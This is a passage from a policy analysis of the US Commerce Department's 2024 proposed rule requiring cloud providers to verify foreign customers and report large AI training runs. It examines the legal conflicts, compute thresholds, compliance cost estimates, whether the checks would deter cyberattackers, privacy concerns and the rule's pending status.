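Salgado and Litt (2024) raised the issue in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, six days before comments closed. Both had experience with such requests. According to CDT, Robert Litt had been the top lawyer for the Director of National Intelligence, and Richard Salgado had run law enforcement and information security at Google.

Citing their article, CDT argued that the general powers in IEEPA cannot override a detailed privacy statute. The act's emergency exception covers only emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury, so a declared national emergency over cyberattacks isn't enough. The customers' nationality probably wouldn't help the Department either, because a federal appeals court held in *Suzlon Energy v. Microsoft* (2011) that the wider statute containing the act protects foreign citizens.

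The Department's best answer might be another exception, the one for consent. CDT considered that exception irrelevant, but a provider could refuse to rent out a very large cluster unless the customer agreed to the report. A court would then have to decide whether consent counts when a federal regulation has in effect forced the customer to give it.

CDT wanted the Department to drop the reports, limit them to providers the act doesn't cover, or explain in detail how the reports comply with the act. BSA suggested that foreign customers who use enough computing should report to the US government themselves, and that providers should only check that they have done so. These reports would cover the amount of computing but not the details of the model.

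BSA's suggestion is probably the best of these. It avoids most of the privacy problem and wouldn't require providers to report information they lack. A dishonest customer could still lie about its identity or plans, but it would struggle to understate the amount of computing, because the provider could compare the notice with what the customer rented.

### Which foreign developers the Department might have heard about

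Under the interim test, the Department would probably have received very few reports. A common way to estimate the operations in a training run is to multiply the number of parameters the model uses at each step by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. The table applies this method to figures published by five foreign developers.

| Developer | Model | Parameters in use × tokens | Operations | Share of 10^26 |
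|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology Innovation Institute, United Arab Emirates | Falcon 180B, September 2023 | 180 billion × 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 | 4% |
| DeepSeek, China | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3% |
| Alibaba, China | Qwen3-235B, April 2025 | 22 billion × 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | 5% |
| Moonshot AI, China | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 32 billion × 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3% |
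| Z.ai, China | GLM-5, February 2026 | 40 billion × 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | 7% |

The Emirati institute, which the government of Abu Dhabi funds, said it had trained Falcon on Amazon's cloud. This is a clear case of a foreign developer training a large model on a US provider's machines, but the training reached 4 percent of the threshold. None of the other four developers is known to have trained its model on an American cloud.

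Mistral AI disclosed the size of its cluster instead. It trained Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, which together have about 3 percent of the capacity in the interim test. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. But xAI is American and used its own machines, so section 7.308 would not have applied.

These estimates leave out later training stages, and some large developers, such as ByteDance, publish too little information to make an estimate. A foreign company may have crossed the threshold without disclosing it, particularly since early 2026.

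The first reports might have come from Google. Google DeepMind's British company, which helps develop the Gemini models, would count as a foreign person despite its American parent. If Google supplied it with US computing for a large enough training run, that could have been a covered transaction. The Department didn't say whether companies in the same group would have to report on each other.

Without a threshold, the proposed rule's broad wording could have covered all five developers in the table, and a great many smaller ones, if they had used an American cloud. The number of reports therefore depended almost entirely on the threshold, which the Department never set.

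#### Chinese customers of American clouds

Chinese organizations rent computing power from American companies. The Information reported in June 2024 that ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, was renting advanced Nvidia chips from the US company Oracle to train AI models. In August 2024, Reuters reported that at least 11 Chinese entities had sought restricted American technology or cloud services, according to public tender documents. Shenzhen University, for example, had paid 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) through a Chinese intermediary for an Amazon cloud account with access to Nvidia chips that the university could not legally import.

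The university's purchase was far too small for a training run of 10^26 operations, which would take about 69 million hours of H100 time at 40 percent utilization. At $2 an hour, that would cost roughly $140 million, about 5,000 times what the university spent. Section 7.303, which covers resellers' identity checks, would have been more useful in this case than a training report, because the intermediary would have had to identify the university. Oracle might have had to report ByteDance, depending on the size of the run and the threshold.

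The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centers. The proposed rule wouldn't apply there if a foreign company owns the servers rather than renting them from an American one, even though American companies designed the chips.

In these cases, Chinese organizations used American clouds to access chips that export controls kept from them. None of these cases is evidence that anyone rented a US cluster to train a model for cyberattacks, which was the danger the Department cited to justify requiring the reports.

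### Whether to require the reports at all

Feldgoise and Dohmen supported customer identification but wanted the Department to delay requiring the AI reports until allied countries adopted matching rules. They warned that allies would object to the US government collecting information about their companies' models, and that developers would move to foreign clouds to avoid the reporting. They suggested that in the meantime the Department could build an online portal for the identification filings and later adapt it for the AI reports.

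The two analysts also thought the Department had not explained the threat. The harm from a model depends largely on how people use it, which officials can't learn from a report on its training. An attacker may not need to train a model at all. Criminals had recently used Llama 2, which anyone could download. The analysts suggested that watching for dangerous uses of models on rented servers might be more precise, if it was technically possible. But this would require monitoring customers much more closely than counting chips does, so the privacy objections would be stronger.

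They wrote that the Department should say so if it had other worries about foreign AI. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had hinted at one shortly before the proposal came out, when she told Reuters that the government restricted exports of AI chips and also had to think about access to the same chips through American clouds. The reports would address that concern better than they would serve the purpose given in the proposed rule, since they would show which foreign companies were using large numbers of chips.

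Waiting for allies also had a drawback, because an agreement could take years. The risk of driving developers abroad was also smaller for the largest training runs than for ordinary cloud services. In April 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in Epoch's dataset of AI supercomputers, so a developer who needed 50,000 chips had few options outside the country. That advantage could shrink as other countries build data centers.

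The eleven associations that signed the joint letter with CCIA asked the Department to move the AI reports into a separate rule and consider limiting them to customers from "countries of concern". SIIA and BSA also wanted a separate rule, and SIIA noted that the government had consulted industry much less about AI training than about customer identification. Limiting the reports by country would have removed most of the friction with allies. A Chinese developer could try to avoid being reported by renting through a company in Singapore, but the words "for, or on behalf of" would still cover the rental if the provider knew the developer was behind it.

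Some commenters were more favorable. BSA accepted that customer checks could help if they gave the government information about only the most capable models. It proposed an international system in which developers would report to their own governments, which would share the information. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on the Commerce Department's Proposed Cloud Computing Rules* (2024) went further, asking for reports on foreign customers whose computing was likely to make it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It argued that IEEPA would allow this under an older national emergency over such weapons. A provider would have as much trouble recognizing a model with those abilities as one that could help hackers, so this reporting requirement would need a compute threshold too.

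The Department would also have had to decide what to do with the reports. CSET's *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule* had listed this as a question for any system that monitors AI training through cloud companies, along with how to identify a large model and how to judge whether its abilities are dangerous. Under the proposed rule, officials could ask for more information, inspect the provider or begin work on a special measure against the customer. But no provider would have to carry out a special measure until 180 days after the Secretary issued it, and a cluster large enough to meet the interim test could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in 29 days.

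## Estimating what compliance would cost

For a significant rule, federal agencies usually publish a regulatory impact analysis, which estimates the rule's costs and benefits. In the preamble to the proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that it would cost US companies between $276,633 and $171.7 million a year. The upper figure is about 620 times the lower one, mostly because the Department didn't know how many companies sell IaaS. The Department also gave no source for the number of customers each company would have to check, so the true cost could fall outside the range.

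### Counting the companies

For its lower count, the Department identified a core group of about 25 providers and assumed that they sell directly to every customer, with no American resellers. For the upper count, it added all 1,812 companies that the Census Bureau listed as telecommunications resellers in 2020, making 1,837. Telecommunications resellers typically buy capacity on other firms' phone and data networks and resell it. The Department conceded that most of them probably don't resell IaaS, but it had no data on how many do.

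The Internet Infrastructure Coalition preferred the census category that includes web hosting and data processing, which had over 17,000 entities in 2021. That is probably too many, since a company that processes payrolls for its clients isn't renting them servers. But the Department's choice is worse, because it includes phone resellers that have nothing to do with the cloud and may leave out small web hosts that rent virtual servers. The Department could have sampled the web hosting category to see how many companies in it sell IaaS.

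### Seven tasks, priced by the hour

The Department estimated the cost of each task by multiplying the number of companies by the share likely to do the work, the hours needed and an hourly wage. It took average wages from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and doubled them to cover benefits and overhead, which gave $118 an hour for an operations manager and $157 for a lawyer.

| Task | Hours per company, low case | Hours per company, high case | Yearly total, low case | Yearly total, high case |
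|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning about the rule | 12, once | 12, once | $3,004 | $397,308 |
| Writing a CIP | 80, once | 80, once | $25,122 | $2,307,484 |
| Running the CIP | 33 a year | 330 a year | $77,880 | $71,532,780 |
| Updating the CIP | 36 a year | 312 a year | $97,440 | $72,789,288 |
| Certifying it annually | 13 a year | 29 a year | $34,580 | $6,644,429 |
| Educating foreign resellers | 130, once | 130, once | $13,082 | $2,883,744 |
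| Processing reports from resellers and on AI training | 28 a year | 80 a year | $25,525 | $15,155,250 |
| **Total** | | | **$276,633** | **$171,710,283** |

The Department spread the one-time costs over ten years at a 7 percent discount rate. Writing a CIP, for example, costs $9,440 once and is included in the totals as $1,256 a year. The rate makes little difference to the totals because most costs recur every year. At 3 percent, the upper total falls only to $170.9 million.

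In the low case, the Department assumed that five of the 25 companies had already done the work needed for a CIP, and it estimated that they would spend nothing on writing, running or updating one. It also included no cost for their annual certification, which would be new for every company.

Running and updating the CIP make up 84 percent of the upper total. The Department assumed that each company would update its CIP three times a year, at $13,208 per update, which is more than it estimated for writing the whole program. It allowed 80 hours of a manager's time for either job but included a lawyer only for the update. It probably underestimated the cost of writing the program, since few companies would adopt one backed by civil and criminal penalties without legal advice. Three full revisions a year also seem excessive for most companies.

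### Testing the number of accounts

The cost of running a CIP depends on how many new accounts a provider has to check. In the low case, 20 companies each open 100 covered accounts per year and spend about 20 minutes checking each one. The industry would spend 660 hours a year checking 2,000 accounts, about a third of one employee's working year.

This estimate is not believable. The Department wrote in the same analysis that four large providers dominate the IaaS market, and those four presumably belong to its core group. A company that sells cloud computing worldwide surely gains more than two foreign customers a week.

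In the high case, each company opens 1,000 covered accounts. That may be too many for a small reseller, but it is far too few for the largest cloud providers. The high case could therefore include too many companies and still leave out much of the cost.

Suppose a hypothetical large provider opens one million new foreign accounts a year. At the Department's own rates, checking them by hand would cost:

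1,000,000 accounts × 0.33 hours × $118 an hour = $38.9 million a year

The work would require about 160 full-time employees. This one provider would spend 500 times the Department's low estimate for running CIPs across the entire industry, and more than half of its high estimate for all 1,837 companies.

A provider of that size would automate most of its million identity checks rather than pay managers to do them all. Suppose it pays an outside service $1 per check, the software clears 95 percent of customers, and staff spend 20 minutes on each of the other 50,000. The yearly cost falls to about $2.9 million. If the software clears only 80 percent, the cost is $8.8 million. The cost therefore depends mainly on how many customers staff must check themselves.

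Software can already compare a passport photograph with a live image of the customer, so ITIF overstated its case when it argued that identity checks remain manual as long as electronic IDs are not widely available. Company records are harder to automate, especially when a provider has to find and verify several beneficial owners. Twenty minutes may be too long for an individual with a valid passport and much too short for a foreign company with a complicated ownership structure.

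The Department also estimated that a report on AI training would take an average of 20 minutes. That might be enough time if a provider only had to name the customer and confirm the training run, but not if it had to ask a foreign developer about four years of security incidents.

The estimate for running a CIP covers only new accounts "subject to the proposed rule". It includes no separate cost for sorting American customers from foreign ones. If the hypothetical provider also opened a million American accounts and spent one minute on each, it would pay about $2 million more. The Department also didn't estimate the cost of checking foreign customers who already had accounts, or of the periodic rechecks.

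### The commenters' figures

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition gave the most detailed criticism of the costs. It compared the Department's $39 per check with a 2022 survey of global banks by Fenergo, which sells compliance software to banks. Banks in the survey spent between $500 and $4,500 on each customer review and took 31 to 210 days to finish one. Nearly all of them had between 500 and 3,000 full-time employees doing this work, and most completed 2,000 to 4,000 reviews a month.

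Those staffing figures imply at least 20 hours of work per review, about 60 times what the Department allowed. But banks also examine where a customer's money comes from, which the proposed rule wouldn't require of cloud providers. No company could spend $500 checking a customer who rents a $5 server. The survey is more useful as a warning about the cost of checking large corporate customers, whose ownership a provider would have to investigate much as a bank does.

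Commenters were also somewhat inconsistent in using banks as the benchmark. Elsewhere in its comment, the Coalition said no one had shown that banking rules were a useful comparison. Voci, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, told the government not to compare the cloud industry with banking, then cited financial institutions' large compliance teams as evidence of what providers would have to build.

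A better objection is that the Department counted only the time of managers and lawyers, and left out engineers, software, outside verification services and secure storage. The Coalition said a provider would have to hire a verification company and rebuild its sign-up process around the new checks. One of its members estimated that a smaller company would spend upwards of $1 million to set up a CIP, over a hundred times the Department's $9,440. That is one estimate from an unnamed company with an interest in the outcome, so it can't be treated as typical of the industry. Still, $9,440 would not pay an engineer for long, and some engineering seems unavoidable for any provider whose customers sign up online.

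The Coalition argued that the Department's estimate of the number of accounts was wrong by "many orders of magnitude", because the web has nearly 200 million live sites and the rule might apply each time a new one signed up with a US provider. That could be true of the low case of 2,000 accounts. But the high case already implies more than 1.8 million new accounts a year, and most of the 200 million sites are neither new nor foreign customers of an American company. The Coalition's members include cloud providers, whose own sign-up numbers would have been better evidence than worldwide totals.

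Other groups objected to the burden without estimating its cost. NetChoice called the identity checks "hugely burdensome", and BSA said they would be difficult and expensive to expand to large numbers of customers. CCIA also expected an indirect cost: attackers would want more stolen accounts to get around the checks, so providers would have to spend more on protecting their customers from theft.

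### Small companies

About 99 percent of the telecommunications resellers in the upper count have fewer than 500 employees. Under the Department's assumptions, a provider without foreign resellers would pay about $12,000 to $84,000 a year. A company with $1 million in annual revenue would spend 1 to 8 percent of it. If the company also had to spend $1 million to set up its CIP, that would add about $133,000 a year over ten years, using the Department's method of annualizing costs.

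Large providers can spread such fixed costs over millions of customers, but a company with 1,000 new foreign accounts a year would pay $133 per account for setup alone. Voci warned that the costs could be prohibitive for small businesses and new entrants, and SIIA expected small and medium-sized companies to suffer most.

The law firm Miller & Chevalier suggested that small resellers consider an agreement to use their provider's CIP. The Department assumed in its calculation that every company would write and update its own. If all 1,812 resellers in the high case adopted their provider's CIP and left the updates to the provider, the upper total would fall by about $74 million, to just under $98 million.

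Federal law requires agencies to consider ways of reducing a rule's burden on small businesses. The Department discussed three choices: issuing no rule, exempting small companies altogether, and adopting the rule as proposed. It rejected the first because both executive orders required a proposal, and the second because attackers could move to the exempt companies. That is a good reason not to exempt every small provider, but it doesn't rule out simpler forms or a later deadline, which the Department didn't discuss as alternatives.

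### The government's own costs

The Department estimated that the proposed rule would cost the government $409,200. It showed the calculation in brackets: 500 notifications, two employees at $102.30 an hour, and an average of ten hours each per notification. Those numbers give a different answer:

500 × 2 × 10 × $102.30 = $1,023,000

The printed total would be correct for an average of four hours. It also equals the cost of two employees who each work 2,000 hours, roughly a year, so the Department may have started from a staffing plan and attached the wrong formula. The Department didn't explain the difference.

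The number of notifications is uncertain too. If each of the 1,837 companies in the upper count sent one, the stated formula would put the cost of reviewing them at almost $3.8 million. The formula covers only that review, and the Department gave no separate figure for inspecting providers or investigating foreign resellers.

The Department separately estimated that the industry would spend about 457,000 hours on paperwork for three groups of tasks. It seems to have averaged its low and high cases, since the 929 companies it expected to update their CIPs are halfway between 20 and 1,837. Both counts are doubtful, so their average isn't evidence of how many companies the rule would cover. The paperwork estimate also includes checking accounts only as an initial task, although the cost estimate correctly repeats it every year.

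### Costs and benefits without a figure

The Department left out what foreign resellers would spend on their own CIPs because those costs would fall on foreign companies. US agencies often focus on domestic costs in this way. But US providers could bear some of the expense if resellers demanded better terms or stopped selling American services. The Department also assumed that all foreign resellers would comply, so it included no cost for ending contracts with those that didn't.

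In its high case, the Department expected 1,378 US providers to have at least one foreign reseller. If each had exactly one, and each reseller's costs matched the high estimate for an American company, foreign resellers would pay about $115 million a year. The Consumer Choice Center said the Department had also not counted the economic effects if customers left American services.

The Department put no dollar value on the benefits either. It said it lacked the data and could not calculate with certainty how many attacks target the IaaS industry, though it called their potential costs "undoubtedly high". Much of its discussion concerns attackers who exploit weaknesses in cloud products to steal data or interrupt services, but identity checks don't repair those weaknesses. The more relevant benefit would come from stopping or tracing customers who rent servers to attack somebody else, and the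 Department didn't estimate how often the checks would do that.

An agency that can't value a rule's benefits can still calculate how large they must be to cover its costs. If preventing one attack saved $10 million, the rule would break even by preventing one attack every 36 years under the low cost estimate, or about 17 a year under the high one. The Department did not make this calculation, and ITIF complained that without better evidence nobody could tell whether the system was worth its cost.

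The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that these failures would make a final rule "arbitrary and capricious", a ground on which courts can strike down regulations. A court probably wouldn't demand a precise dollar value for national security, but it would be more likely to object if the Department finalized the rule without answering the criticism of its account numbers. The Department could have corrected the largest error in its estimate by asking the four dominant providers how many foreign accounts they open each year.

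## Judging whether identification would stop misuse

The Department proposed identity checks because it believed they would make American servers harder to misuse and attackers easier to trace. The checks would not be equally useful for preventing an attack, finding the attacker afterwards and keeping the same attacker from coming back. Commenters concentrated on prevention, where the case for the rule is weakest.

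### The comment record

Akin Gump's count of 522 comments on the 2024 proposal may not be exact, because the U.S. Department of Commerce (2021) had already used the same docket, DOC-2021-0007, for its advance notice. If the law firm used the docket total, its count could include the 21 comments from 2021 and late ones such as the MPA's February 2022 filing. That would still leave about 500 for 2024.

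There seems to be no official breakdown of the comments by type of author or opinion. The organizations that published theirs are mostly trade associations, including CCIA, BSA, NetChoice and the Consumer Technology Association (2024). Microsoft, several think tanks, a consumer group, and civil liberties and human rights groups also commented. These are a small part of the 522 comments, so individuals and lesser-known companies probably sent most of the rest.

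Critics clearly outnumber supporters among the organizations, though most critics said they shared the goal of keeping foreign attackers off American servers. According to Akin Gump, some commenters wanted the Department to abandon the disclosure requirements, and others wanted the rule to cover fewer products and providers. Copyright holders wanted it to also cover domain name registrars and registries, and ideally to make those companies take down pirate domains, according to RightsTech's *Rightsholders Want U.S. KYC Proposal to Include Domain Name Services* (2024).

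The balance of comments for and against the rule isn't a good measure of its merits. Companies that would have to pay for the checks had a strong reason to write, while the people the checks might protect don't know that they're the ones at risk.

### The advisory report behind the criticism

The President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC) concluded in a 2023 report that identity checks on foreign customers "would be unlikely to decrease" the abuse of American infrastructure. CCIA, the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, ITIF and Voci all relied on that report in their comments, so their agreement on this point is closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

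NSTAC based its conclusion on briefings from officials, companies and other experts. It didn't measure anything itself, and it reported that nobody had shown it a rigorous study of the policy options or good data on the scale of the abuse. One government briefer had no data on whether identity checks would be useful. Others thought the checks would improve threat monitoring by standardizing the information providers collect. With so little data, "unlikely" is an expert judgment, made by industry executives with an interest in the outcome. NSTAC's chair at the time was a vice president of Microsoft.

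NSTAC was also assessing the 2021 cyber order, not the proposed rule, which came out four months later. It objected to collecting national identification numbers, which the Department then dropped. Its briefers complained that the order didn't clearly deal with foreign resellers' customers, and the Department then added duties for the resellers. But the report's main argument, that skilled attackers will get around the checks, applies equally to the proposed rule.

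### Deterring an attack

An identity check makes renting a server slower, more expensive and riskier. An attacker who can't pass it might give up or choose another method. Some evidence suggests that even state hackers prefer to avoid such checks. In July 2018 US prosecutors charged twelve Russian military intelligence officers with hacking the Democratic Party. The officers had rented a server in Arizona to control their malware, using fictitious names and paying mainly in bitcoin. Prosecutors wrote that bitcoin let the officers avoid banks, which would have scrutinized their identities more closely.

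The proposed checks would probably have caught a purely fictitious name, but the officers could have used a real one. ITIF argued that the people the government most wants to find are the most likely to cheat, and listed four ways to do so: stolen payment details, false identities, chains of shell companies and verified accounts bought from criminals.

Another Russian group had already passed identity checks by using other people's details. According to a February 2018 indictment, the Internet Research Agency, which ran fake American social media accounts, rented space on US servers to hide its location. It also used the Social Security numbers and birth dates of real Americans to open accounts at PayPal, which checks identities. A cloud provider would probably have accepted the same details, so the rule probably would not have stopped this group.

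The rule would also make an American identity more valuable, because a U.S. person would face lighter checks than a foreigner. The Institute for Security and Technology expected attackers to recruit Americans as front men, or to invent American customers and sign up from a US internet address. SentiLink (2025), a company that sells fraud detection, described a market in the identities of immigrants who have left the United States. An established credit record can sell for more than $1,000, which would deter a spammer who wants a $5 server but is a minor expense for a ransomware gang or a government. Many attackers wouldn't need to buy one, since a provider might accept a billing address and a signed declaration.

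Attackers can also hijack other people's machines instead of renting servers. ITIF and CCIA both cited Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group that broke into American critical infrastructure and stayed in some networks for at least five years. It used stolen logins and sent its traffic through hijacked home and office routers. Customer checks at a cloud company would not have caught either tactic. The rule would therefore not address a large part of the problem, though it might still stop attackers who rent servers.

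The Internet Infrastructure Coalition made a weaker version of the argument when it said that a criminal could just as easily buy a used laptop and connect to public Wi-Fi. An attacker working from abroad would find that hard to do inside the United States, and could not replace a laptop in minutes, as they could a rented server.

#### Moving to foreign providers

Attackers who don't want to identify themselves could rent servers from one of many hosts outside the United States. The US Treasury sanctioned two Russian hosting companies, Zservers in February 2025 and Media Land that November, for renting servers to ransomware gangs, including LockBit. The proposed rule would not apply to such companies when they rent out their own machines in Russia.

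But American servers have an advantage over Russian ones for attackers, who rent them to make foreign traffic look domestic, as the Institute for Security and Technology explained in its project on cloud abuse. In the SolarWinds intrusion, according to FireEye, the attackers mostly used rented servers in the victim's own country. If the rule pushed such attackers abroad, companies could more easily notice or block their traffic. US intelligence agencies could also watch them more freely, because the agencies face stricter limits at home. NSTAC recognized part of this when it wrote that a move abroad would bring different "challenges and opportunities" for different agencies. The police would be worse off because they depend on American court orders.

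Identifying customers would probably have a modest deterrent effect overall. It would most deter people with little money or skill, and least deter the state hackers whom the Department cited to justify the rule.

### Tracing the attacker afterwards

The second argument is that the rule would give investigators better records. In NSTAC's example of an attack through a rented server, the hosting company may already see the attacker's billing details, the places the attacker logged in from and any other servers on the same account. The rule would add a verified name and require every provider to log foreign customers' access and keep the records for two years.

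A customer may give a false name, but the other records can still be useful. In the 2018 hacking case, the officers often used a new email account for each purchase, but they sometimes paid for servers, domain names and other accounts from the same pool of bitcoin. Payment records therefore helped connect purchases that seemed to come from different people. The rule would require every provider to keep foreign customers' wallet addresses. The case shows that such records matter, but investigators solved it without the rule, so it isn't evidence that providers lack them.

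ITIF doubted that collecting a standard set of customer details would help, because investigators need different information for different attacks. This objection is reasonable for a beneficial owner's home address, but weaker for payment details and access logs, which are useful in most investigations. The Department could have achieved much of the rule's benefit for tracing misuse by requiring only those records, without identity documents such as passports.

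The rule would not give officials faster access to customer records, because they would still need legal process. The identity checks could improve what officials eventually find, but would rarely help stop an attack in progress.

#### A reseller that asked for only an email address

The case that fits the rule best is Cloudzy, a reseller that rented servers from other hosting providers and sublet them. Its customers needed only an email address and could pay in cryptocurrency. In August 2023 the security firm Halcyon published an investigation linking Cloudzy's servers to ransomware gangs and to hacking groups working for several governments, including those of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Halcyon estimated that 40 to 60 percent of the servers supported malicious activity, while Cloudzy's chief executive told Reuters that the share was about 2 percent.

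Cloudzy was registered in the United States, but Halcyon concluded that its staff worked in Tehran. Under the proposed rule, Cloudzy would count as a U.S. IaaS provider and would have to verify its foreign customers. The companies that supplied its servers would have to identify any foreign beneficial owner of Cloudzy. Either check could have exposed a problem that the suppliers had apparently missed. But because Cloudzy was not a foreign reseller, the suppliers would not have had to supervise its checks.

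### Blocking a return under a new name

A provider that has verified an expelled customer's identity can refuse the same person next time, so an attacker needs a new identity for each attempt with that provider. This would be a real obstacle for someone who loses a server every day. But the CIP rules don't require providers to share the names of expelled customers, so one convincing false identity could work at Amazon, then Microsoft, then a dozen smaller companies.

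Funnull, a Philippine company that the Treasury sanctioned in May 2025, is a well-documented example. In January 2025, the security firm Silent Push reported that Funnull had rented more than 1,200 internet addresses from Amazon and nearly 200 from Microsoft. The two companies had shut down nearly all of them, but Funnull kept acquiring new ones every few weeks.

The network behind Funnull was operating again after the sanctions, according to a Silent Push report that Fixed Intel reposted. It was using "account mules", people who obtain accounts for somebody else, to get access to the services of Amazon, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft.

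The rule's checks would have had a mixed effect. While Funnull was renting under its own name, a provider would have had to identify Funnull's owners and, if Funnull was reselling IaaS, make it check its own customers. A company that knowingly served fraudsters would probably have written an identification program and ignored it. A mule with a genuine passport would pass the check, but investigators would still have the name of a real person to question, which they wouldn't get from a stolen credit card.

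Front companies work in a similar way. The Treasury sanctioned Aeza Group, another Russian host, in July 2025. In November it sanctioned Hypercore, a British company, saying that Aeza had moved its network to Hypercore to escape the first sanctions. If a company like Hypercore rented American servers, the provider would have to ask who owned it. The company might name a stand-in, and the provider would have no easy way to tell.

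These cases suggest that identity checks work better when providers also monitor accounts. A provider that recognizes how an expelled customer sets up servers can refuse that customer's next account, even if the customer presents a different passport.

### ITIF's demand for evidence and the supporters' case

ITIF complained more broadly that the government had declared an emergency over foreign cyber activity in 2015 but, nearly a decade later, had published little about how attackers use rented servers. It wanted the administration, before imposing the checks, to explain how they would stop a group like Volt Typhoon. It also warned that the checks would take money and staff away from detecting attacks.

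The critics' request for evidence is fair, but their standard is too high. A rule that stops or exposes many ordinary criminals can be worthwhile even if it does nothing about the best hackers in China. The critics had no measurements of their own either. ITIF's most useful proposal was that, if the Department went ahead anyway, it should first collect baseline data, then review whether the rule was identifying attackers or just making them change their methods. The Department could also have tested the checks on one type of product, such as cheap virtual servers, and compared the rate of abuse before and after.

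The fullest argument for identification came in the earlier round of comments. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Comments on the Advanced Notice Of Proposed Rulemaking* supported basic checks, arguing that courts and police can't enforce the law against people they can't find. It also argued that providers have too little reason to check customers on their own because victims bear most of the harm from anonymous accounts.

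NSTAC, by contrast, described incentives for providers to keep abusive customers out, since these customers often don't pay their bills and damage a provider's reputation. The incentive depends on the customer. A provider loses money on an attacker who pays with a stolen card, but it can profit from one who pays reliably in bitcoin, as Cloudzy's business seems to show.

The center favored a simple system with a few checks at sign-up, later rechecks and no required technology, and it accepted that the rules would miss some cases. The proposed rule follows much of this advice on methods but would require considerably more information.

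Supporters also pointed to banks' identity checks. NSTAC could find no study comparing the banking and cloud industries, and some of the financial experts who briefed it thought their own checks had limited value. Voci added that banks in different countries follow common standards, while foreign cloud companies generally don't check identities.

### Privacy

CDT shared BSA's worry that stored identity records would attract hackers. In October 2025, for example, the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at an outside contractor might have exposed government ID photos of about 70,000 users, many of them submitted to prove the users' age. CCIA noted that the proposal contrasted awkwardly with rules the Justice Department was drafting in 2024 to keep Americans' sensitive data away from hostile governments.

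CDT worried especially about Americans. It thought only a few documents, such as a passport or a green card, would prove that a customer was a U.S. person, because foreign visitors can also get a driver's license. CDT overlooked that the definition also includes anyone located in the United States, so evidence of an American home would often be enough.

The best reply is CDT's own remedy. The Department could require providers to destroy an American's documents promptly after checking them, and to keep less information about foreigners for a shorter time. Thieves would then have far less valuable data to steal, though investigators would lose a little evidence.

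### Anonymous speech

The Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) called the rule a threat to online free speech. In its *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024), the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, human rights groups and others, warned of the risk to civil society organizations and marginalized people. One of NSTAC's briefers feared that people under authoritarian governments would avoid American services in case their security police obtained the records.

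Supporters can answer that the rule's text covers only people who rent servers. A dissident could still post anonymously on a blogging site, because only the company running the site would have to identify itself to the cloud provider. The US Constitution protects anonymous speech, but the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations abroad have no First Amendment rights. The International Center for Law & Economics also argued that anonymity is one value among several.

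Outline, a tool from Google's sister company Jigsaw, lets people set up a private VPN on a rented server and share it with friends to get around censorship. Under the proposed rule, only the person renting the server would have to give a name. An activist in Iran could ask somebody abroad to rent it, but not every activist has such a contact. The Department could have exempted small servers for recognized human rights groups, but that would have given attackers another identity to imitate.

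### Loss of business to foreign clouds

NetChoice, Voci and ITIF all predicted that honest foreign customers would leave American providers. NSTAC's briefers thought that Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Huawei would gain most, especially in developing countries. ITIF expected European governments to use the rule to justify restrictions on American clouds, as France had done with the CLOUD Act. The commenters did not estimate how many customers would leave.

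India provides a partial test. In April 2022 its cybersecurity agency ordered cloud, virtual server and VPN companies to keep validated customer names and addresses for at least five years. ExpressVPN, NordVPN and Surfshark responded by removing their servers from the country. Their exit supports the warning for services that sell privacy, but it is weaker evidence for ordinary cloud computing, since the large American providers stayed. No study seems to have measured whether the Indian rule reduced attacks.

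Europe's experience suggests that most business customers don't easily leave American cloud providers. Worries about American access to data grew after the CLOUD Act in 2018 and the court ruling against Privacy Shield in 2020. Yet European providers' share of their home market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022, according to the market research firm Synergy. An identity check is a small nuisance compared with the expense of moving a company's systems to another cloud.

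New customers and those renting small servers are more likely to go elsewhere, because they have little to move. An attacker who wants to act quickly and anonymously can also hide most easily among these customers, so exempting them to protect sales would make the rule much less effective. Agreeing on common checks with allied governments would reduce the problem, and NetChoice proposed international cooperation on security standards. Until then, American providers would have to ask for documents that many of their foreign competitors don't require.

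## What happened to the rule after comments closed

The Department stopped taking comments on 29 April 2024. As of 5 December 2026, it appears not to have issued a final rule, published a revised proposal or formally withdrawn the original. A proposed rule does not expire, so the cloud rule is still pending and is not legally binding.

### The Biden administration's last months

In May 2024, the White House updated its plan for carrying out Biden's cybersecurity strategy. The new version, *National Cybersecurity Strategy Implementation Plan Version 2* (2024), covers 100 initiatives, one of which was for the Department to publish the proposed cloud rule. It was the only initiative under the heading "Prevent Abuse of U.S.-Based Infrastructure". The plan gives only its title, as it does for finished work, and includes no further step for making the rule final.

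The same plan did call for the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, to finish a different rule, on reporting attacks against critical infrastructure, by September 2025. Congress had required that rule by statute, which probably explains the difference. Nobody had set a deadline for a final cloud rule, and both executive orders gave the Secretary of Commerce deadlines only for proposing regulations.

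The proposal itself was late. The July 2023 version of the *National Cybersecurity Strategy Implementation Plan*, available in the Cyber Policy Portal, gave the Department until the end of September 2023 to publish it, and the Department missed that date by four months. When the deadline passed, Biden had not yet signed the AI order and the planned rule was based only on the 2021 cyber order, so the AI training reports can't explain why the Department missed it.

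In October 2024, the White House announced that agencies had completed on schedule every action the AI order required in its first year. By that measure, the Department had met its obligation when it published the proposal.

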